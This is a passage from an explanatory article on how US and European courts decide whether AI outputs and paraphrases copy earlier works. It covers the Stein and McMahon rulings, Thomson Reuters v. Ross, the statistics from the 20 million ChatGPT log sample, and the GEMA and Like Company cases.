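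No court appears to have ruled on the dispute, but some of the organisations that distribute chardet have avoided the new version. Beasley (2026) started a discussion of the dispute on the mailing list of Fedora, a Linux distribution, and offered to stay on version 6.0.0 for the time being. Fedora's *python3-chardet* package page still lists a 6.0.0 release for Fedora 45. In July 2026 OpenEmbedded, a project for building Linux systems for small devices, rejected a proposal by Anavi (2026) to upgrade *python3-chardet* to version 7.4.3. Reviewers cited the licence controversy and noted that Debian, another Linux distribution, was also avoiding the 7.x releases.

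## What courts have counted as copying when the words differ

Judges have ruled on several AI cases in which a text paraphrases an earlier work, but nobody has asked a court whether the new version of chardet derives from the old one.

### The US test

In the United States, the owner of a valid copyright has to prove two things:

- **Actual copying.** An admission, a draft or a software log can prove this directly. Otherwise the owner can show that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works share features that would be unlikely without copying.
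- **Substantial similarity.** The defendant's text must resemble the protected expression in the original closely enough. Facts, ideas and stock elements don't count.

Any shared feature can help prove copying, even one that copyright doesn't protect. The planted phone-book entries in *Feist v. Rural*, for example, helped show that Feist had copied but didn't make the copying unlawful. Fewer features count toward substantial similarity. When a work mixes protected and unprotected material, New York's federal courts apply the "more discerning observer" test, under which the works must still seem substantially similar to an ordinary person who sets the unprotected parts aside.

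Independent creation defeats a copyright claim, because someone who never drew on a work hasn't copied it. Judge Learned Hand wrote in 1936 that if a man who had never known Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn" composed it anew, he would be an author too. But a defendant can infringe by copying unknowingly. In 1976 a court found that George Harrison had subconsciously copied an earlier song, "He's So Fine", in "My Sweet Lord".

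A language model usually has access to a work because it was in the training data or because software fetched it while the model was answering. The four Varn bridge texts show how the two parts of the test can give different answers. The outcomes for these texts are what a court would likely decide, not actual rulings.

| Text | Actual copying? | Protected expression taken? | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
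| Verbatim and near-verbatim copies | Yes | Yes, but a 24-word factual report has little protection | Possible infringement |
| Blogger's paraphrase | Yes, and the chatbot session proves it | Probably not, because it shares only facts in an obvious order | Probably no infringement |
| Radio report | No | No, only facts and a routine opening | No infringement |

A good detector would flag the blogger's paraphrase, and the blogger would probably still win in court.

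Some authors have argued that every output of a model trained on their books is an infringing derivative work, whether or not it resembles them. Judges in California rejected this argument in 2023 and 2024. Whitford reported in May 2026 that US judges were still requiring claimants to plausibly allege substantial similarity (*US judges stay true to 'substantial similarity' test*). Experts interviewed for Law360's *News Orgs Need To Show AI Uses More Than Just Facts* said this means news publishers must show that a chatbot uses their prose and not just their facts. Publishers can instead argue that AI training dilutes the market for journalism.

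### Summaries of news and summaries of novels

Three rulings by federal judges in New York in 2025 dealt with AI summaries:

| Judge and defendants | Disputed output | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Sidney Stein, OpenAI and Microsoft | ChatGPT's summaries of news articles | Not substantially similar |
| Sidney Stein, OpenAI and Microsoft (October) | A detailed summary of *A Game of Thrones* and an outline for a sequel | A jury could find them substantially similar |
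| Colleen McMahon, Cohere (November) | "Substitutive summaries" of news articles, many with copied passages | The claim can proceed |

The news summaries in the first ruling restated material that copyright doesn't protect. They also differed from the articles in style, tone, length and sentence structure, according to *In Re OpenAI Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, the law firm Loeb & Loeb's account of the October decision. OpenAI argued that ChatGPT's summaries of novels were no different from those news summaries.

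Stein disagreed. He found that the authors had adequately alleged actual copying by claiming that OpenAI had access to their books and that the outputs were based on them. He also held that an observer could easily find the summary of George R. R. Martin's novel substantially similar to the book, partly because it conveyed the book's "overall tone and feel" by repeating its plot, characters and themes. He reached the same conclusion about the sequel outline, which used the novel's setting, plot and characters.

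Courts treated fiction and news differently because novelists invent the events they describe. Anyone may retell the news of a bridge closure, since the reporter didn't invent it, but a detailed sequence of invented events is part of the novelist's expression. If the Varn closure were an episode in a long novel, a chatbot that retold the whole plot at the same level of detail could infringe even if it shared no phrases with the book.

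The amount of detail matters too. "Noble families fight over a throne" is an idea that anyone may use, while a chapter-by-chapter retelling takes much of what the author created. No fixed number of details separates the two. *Judge Stein issues opinion denying OpenAI's motion to dismiss claim*, a post on the AI copyright blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, quotes Stein as calling most of the authors' other examples "significantly less detailed". He didn't rule on those. A software count of shared plot events could help a jury compare two texts, but it couldn't establish how many events are too many.

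The principle that a retelling in different words can infringe copyright predates today's chatbots. In 1993 the federal appeals court for New York held that a guidebook infringed the copyright in the television series *Twin Peaks* by recounting its episodes in detail.

In *Nihon Keizai Shimbun v. Comline* (1999), the same appeals court held that most of the disputed English abstracts of Japanese news articles infringed, because they followed the articles' structure and wording so closely that they were almost translations. Checking for n-gram overlap would not have detected this copying, because the English abstracts shared no run of words with the Japanese articles.

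OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) cites the *Comline* case for a different point, that summarising and recasting facts isn't infringement. The two uses of the case are compatible, because Comline was free to report the facts but not to reproduce the newspaper's way of presenting them. A court has to separate the facts from their presentation in each text.

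### What the Cohere ruling covers

McMahon's ruling of November 2025 dealt with different outputs from Stein's ruling on news summaries, so the two do not necessarily conflict. Cohere sells language models to businesses. Its Command models can fetch web pages and use them to answer a question, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Advanced Local Media LLC v. Cohere Inc*, the publishers alleged that the answers included full copies of articles, long excerpts and summaries that could replace the originals.

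Cohere argued that many of the summaries put the facts into new sentences and copied little or no protected expression. McMahon accepted that nobody owns the facts and considered only the original elements of the publishers' presentation. She found that the publishers had plausibly alleged enough copying of those elements, including the articles' organisation, writing style and punctuation. She declined to set a fixed minimum amount of copying.

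*Reflections on Judge McMahon's denial of partial motion to dismiss*, a post on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, reports that 50 of the publishers' 75 examples reproduced articles verbatim and the other 25 mixed verbatim copying with close paraphrase. The post suggests that Cohere may have meant its argument to cover only outputs without copied passages, but McMahon didn't read it that way. Because none of the examples was a pure paraphrase, her decision only weakly supports the claim that a fully reworded news summary infringes, and it leaves Stein's earlier ruling intact.

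The Cohere case also shows that access and similarity can occur separately. When retrieval was switched off and a user asked for a particular article, Command often invented one and put the publisher's name on it. These articles didn't reproduce a source, so the publishers challenged them under trademark law.

The two rulings that favoured copyright owners were decisions on motions to dismiss, in which a judge assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true and asks whether the claim could succeed. Stein held only that a reasonable jury could find the *Game of Thrones* summary similar. He explicitly took no view on fair use, the US doctrine that permits some unauthorised copying.

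The evidence may look weaker later in the case. The publishers' investigators produced the Cohere examples, and Cohere said they had to break its terms of service to do so. McMahon held that this didn't matter yet. The blog argues that it should matter at trial, where evidence that ordinary users receive such outputs would count for more than examples that skilled investigators forced the system to produce.

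OpenAI has since argued, in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the authors' case, that ChatGPT's book summaries are no different from those anyone can read free online and haven't harmed sales. That argument concerns fair use and doesn't settle whether a detailed summary takes protected expression, since some of the free summaries might infringe too.

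### The three-way comparison in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*

Judge Stephanos Bibas compared texts himself to detect copying in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal database whose editors write headnotes, short statements of the points of law in court opinions. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to train a search engine that would answer legal questions with passages from opinions. After Thomson Reuters refused it a licence, ROSS commissioned about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, graded by how well they answered it. The contractors who wrote the memos used thousands of headnotes to frame the questions.

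Although people did this rewording rather than a language model, it is still a useful test case because a question could resemble a headnote without coming from it. The headnote was based on a court opinion that anyone is free to use, and the question's writer might have worked directly from that opinion.

Bibas therefore compared each question with both the headnote and the opinion. An invented example shows how this works. Suppose that an opinion reads as follows:

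> We cannot accept that a town that knew about the cracks for a year and posted no warning may escape liability to a driver hit by the falling beam.

The headnote is "Town that knows of defect in bridge and fails to warn is liable to injured motorist." Two memo writers then ask about the same point of law:

| Question | Different words also in the headnote | Different words also in the opinion |
|---|---|---|
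| Is a town that knows of a defect in a bridge and fails to warn liable to an injured motorist? | 15 of 17 | 6 of 17 |
| Can a town escape liability if it knew of the cracks for a year and posted no warning? | 3 of 17 | 14 of 17 |

Whoever wrote the top question almost certainly used the headnote, while the other writer seems to have used the opinion. Similarity between the top question and the headnote is not enough to show copying, because both could have drawn on the opinion. Comparing them with the opinion shows how much of the similarity their common source could explain.

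Bibas read 2,830 headnotes and their matching questions and compared them without using a word count. In February 2025 he ruled that ROSS had copied 2,243 of the headnotes, or 79%, because the matching questions followed the headnotes so closely, and the opinions so little, that no reasonable juror could conclude otherwise. According to Jenner & Block's *Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use*, he left thousands of other headnotes for trial.

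The batch Bibas checked consisted of questions that ROSS's own expert had described as close to the headnotes and significantly different from the opinions, so the 79% isn't an estimate of how often the memo writers copied.

His method probably misses some copying. Westlaw's editors generally follow the court's own language, and when a headnote nearly quotes the opinion, a question copied from the headnote is equally close to both, so the comparison can't show which one the writer used. The method therefore favours precision over recall, which suits a ruling that takes the issue away from a jury.

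Bibas could also have found copying where there was none, because he had no negative control, such as questions by lawyers who had seen only the opinions. If there is one obvious way to state a point of law, independent writers will often arrive at it, much as independent solvers can arrive at the same short proof. Copyright law's merger doctrine addresses this by denying protection to wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. Bibas rejected ROSS's merger defence because there are many ways to express a point of law. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the appeals court's later ruling got merger wrong.

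The memos also contained a clue to copying that didn't depend on the wording of the questions. Montgomery-Reeves (2026) notes in the appeals court's opinion, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, that the passage a memo graded "great" was most often the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. This is weak evidence of copying in a single memo, because a careful independent writer might also choose the most relevant passage.

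On substantial similarity, Bibas relied on the same comparison and his own judgment. He said he was well placed to decide because he was "an ordinary user of Westlaw headnotes," according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit.

### What the Third Circuit decided

On 29 September 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld Bibas's ruling. It held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that ROSS's use of them was not fair use, because ROSS wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the material for a very similar purpose.

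ROSS didn't dispute on appeal that the memo writers had copied headnotes or that it was responsible for what they did. The appeals court therefore neither approved nor rejected the method that Bibas, the trial judge, used to detect copying.

The ruling's effect on chatbots is also uncertain. ROSS's tool returned existing passages from opinions without writing anything new. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court stressed that this wasn't a generative AI case, although copyright lawyers expect parties in such cases to test its reasoning almost immediately.

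### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

Bibas could read a few thousand short questions, but the news cases against OpenAI concern the outputs of a service with more than a billion users. The claimants are *The New York Times*, the publishers of the *Daily News* and seven other newspapers, the media company Ziff Davis, the Center for Investigative Reporting and *The Intercept*. They allege that ChatGPT reproduces their articles verbatim or closely summarises them.

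To find out how often this happens, the publishers asked for 120 million conversation logs, and OpenAI offered 20 million with personal details removed. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Stein upheld a magistrate judge's order that OpenAI hand over those 20 million. The ruling was about evidence. The figures below come from arguments the parties have made since.

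OpenAI says that its expert found 24 verbatim reproductions of the publishers' articles in the sample:

$$\frac{24}{20{,}000{,}000}=0.0000012=0.00012\%$$

That is one conversation in about 833,000. OpenAI's brief also gives the rates it attributes to the publishers' own experts. The last column converts each rate to a count in a sample of 20 million.

| Whose expert | Rate | Conversations per 20 million |
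|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.00012% | 24 |
| *The Times* and the *Daily News* group | 0.00011% | 22 |
| Ziff Davis | 0.00002% | 4 |
| Center for Investigative Reporting | 0.000008% | 1.6 |
| *The Intercept* | 0.000002% | 0.4 |

The number of conversations found must be a whole number, not 0.4, so at least one of these experts must have searched a larger collection. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*, the parties' opening expert reports identified 68 alleged reproductions in 108 million conversations, or about one in 1.6 million.

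OpenAI says the publishers' rates confirm its own. If each expert looked only for their own client's articles, the rates should be added together, but the sum, 0.00014%, is still close to OpenAI's figure. Both sides' searches suggest that long verbatim copies of these articles are rare in the logs they examined.

The copied passages were also short. OpenAI puts the longest at 29 words in one analysis and 43 in another. In the authors' case, OpenAI says at most 0.00007% of logs reproduced text from the claimants' books, usually a few dozen words. That would be 14 conversations in 20 million.

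A low rate can still mean many copies. At one in 833,000, a billion conversations would contain about 1,200. The rate also depends on which conversations are counted, and these include ones about recipes, homework and computer code. If only 1% concerned the news, the rate among those would be 0.012%, or one in about 8,300.

### The publishers' matching rules

As with commercial checkers, any count of verbatim copies depends on how long a match must be. The publishers have set out exact matching rules for a different purpose, which is to show that particular articles were in the defendants' data. PPC Land describes them:

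- *The Times* and the *Daily News* group ask for judgment on an article only if 80% of its three-word sequences appear in the defendants' copy and the two texts share a run of 16 words. They first remove quotations and non-letter characters.
- Ziff Davis counts an exact match when 95% of the words in one text also appear in the other. It counts a revised version when the share is at least 80% and the single-word Jaccard coefficient is above 50%.

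The near-verbatim copy of the Varn story would not meet the rule used by *The Times*. It keeps 17 of the original's 22 three-word runs (77%), and its longest shared run is 12 words. It would meet the Ziff Davis rule, because it keeps 23 of the original's 24 words (96%). The blogger's paraphrase would meet neither rule. Both rules are sensible for finding stored copies of whole articles, where two small edits would hardly matter, but they can't measure paraphrase in a chatbot's answers.

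### Attempts to provoke copying

Both sides also tested the models directly. OpenAI's expert wrote prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no verbatim reproduction in more than 68,000 outputs. If the outputs were independent, that result would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 23,000. The expert then used adversarial prompts, designed to force copying, on 19 articles and obtained on average 2.3% of their text.

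Experts for three of the publisher groups used more than 250 million prompts and some non-public models. By OpenAI's account, they extracted parts of fewer than 2.6% of the articles, and on average less than 4.4% of the text of each. Averages like these can hide exceptions, as they did for the books Cooper and colleagues tested. The tests also concern older models, since the latest at issue in the authors' case are GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

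### Whether the sample is fair

The publishers dispute that the 20 million conversations are representative. In a July 2026 motion for sanctions (News Plaintiffs, 2026), they argued that OpenAI had deleted billions of conversations after the first lawsuit began. They also said it had replaced about 10% of the conversations chosen for the sample, some because of deletions and others because of a processing error. As a result, they said, the sample contains too few conversations in which ChatGPT fetched live web pages. They added that the remaining redactions hide some publishers' names and web addresses, which makes searching harder.

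The size of any distortion depends on what the missing conversations contained. If the 2 million replaced conversations had been ordinary, the expected number of verbatim copies would barely change. If they had contained such copies at ten times the rate of the rest, a complete sample would have had about 46 instead of 24, nearly doubling the rate but leaving it below one in 400,000. The shortage of web-retrieval conversations could matter more, because in those the model has the article's text in its input.

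The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to find that the full logs would have shown substantial copying. PPC Land reports that in their own motion for judgment, the publishers pressed the output claims only against Microsoft because they consider the issue premature against OpenAI until the court rules on sanctions.

### Why the count leaves out paraphrase

Even a perfect search for verbatim text in a perfect sample would measure only one of the publishers' two allegations. It would not count the blogger's version of the Varn story, for example. OpenAI itself describes ChatGPT as answering in the model's own words. If the model usually rewords what it takes from an article, most of the copying would be paraphrase, and even if 24 is the right count of verbatim copies, it would not show how many paraphrases the sample contained.

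Counting paraphrases would be much harder. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 closely paraphrased one of the publishers' articles. The sample would contain 2,000 such conversations, more than 80 times the verbatim count. A detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would correctly flag 1,800 of them and wrongly flag about 200,000 others. Reviewers would then need to check whether each flagged answer followed one article or only the news by comparing it with other reports of the same event, as Bibas compared questions with court opinions. A statistical test of dependence might help rank the flagged answers, but it has the same difficulty with facts that many articles share.

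OpenAI mainly argues in reply that an answer paraphrasing facts from an article is lawful, so the number of such answers doesn't matter. Stein's ruling on news summaries supports this for answers that take only facts, but it wouldn't protect an answer that tracked an article's structure and phrasing, as the *Comline* abstracts did. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that any claim that a particular output is substantially similar to an article would need a separate analysis.

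OpenAI's expert concluded that the source would have been obvious to the user in 63 of the 68 alleged reproductions. Naming a source can answer a charge of plagiarism, but it doesn't by itself make copying lawful.

In September 2026, both sides asked for summary judgment, a decision without a trial. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) describes OpenAI's reply of 23 October, which repeats the figure of 24. Stein hadn't ruled by 2 November, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026). The US government supports OpenAI's fair use defence. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, supports neither side and argues that training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably isn't.

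### Song lyrics in Munich and a news summary in Hungary

European courts also have to rule out coincidence, though they don't apply the US test. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a German music-rights society sued after ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine German songs in response to simple prompts. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in GEMA's favour. It held that OpenAI's models contained the lyrics, that both this memorisation and the outputs infringed copyright, and that OpenAI was responsible for the outputs rather than the users who wrote the prompts.

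The Munich court inferred memorisation by comparing the outputs with the lyrics in the training data. It ruled out chance because the lyrics were long and complex. Cooper and colleagues' test for memorised books uses the same reasoning but quantifies it. The court also found that the original elements of the lyrics were still recognisable in the outputs. That finding could cover outputs with small changes in wording, but the case didn't involve a song's story retold in entirely new words.

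In *Like Company v. Google*, a Hungarian publisher sued over a Google chatbot's summary of its article about a singer's plan to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. In April 2025 a Hungarian court asked the EU Court of Justice, among other questions, whether a chatbot communicates a press publication to the public when its answer contains text partly identical to the publisher's page. The EU right that protects press publishers doesn't cover facts, single words or very short extracts. To infringe that right, the chatbot's summary would therefore have to contain more of the article than the news about the dolphins.
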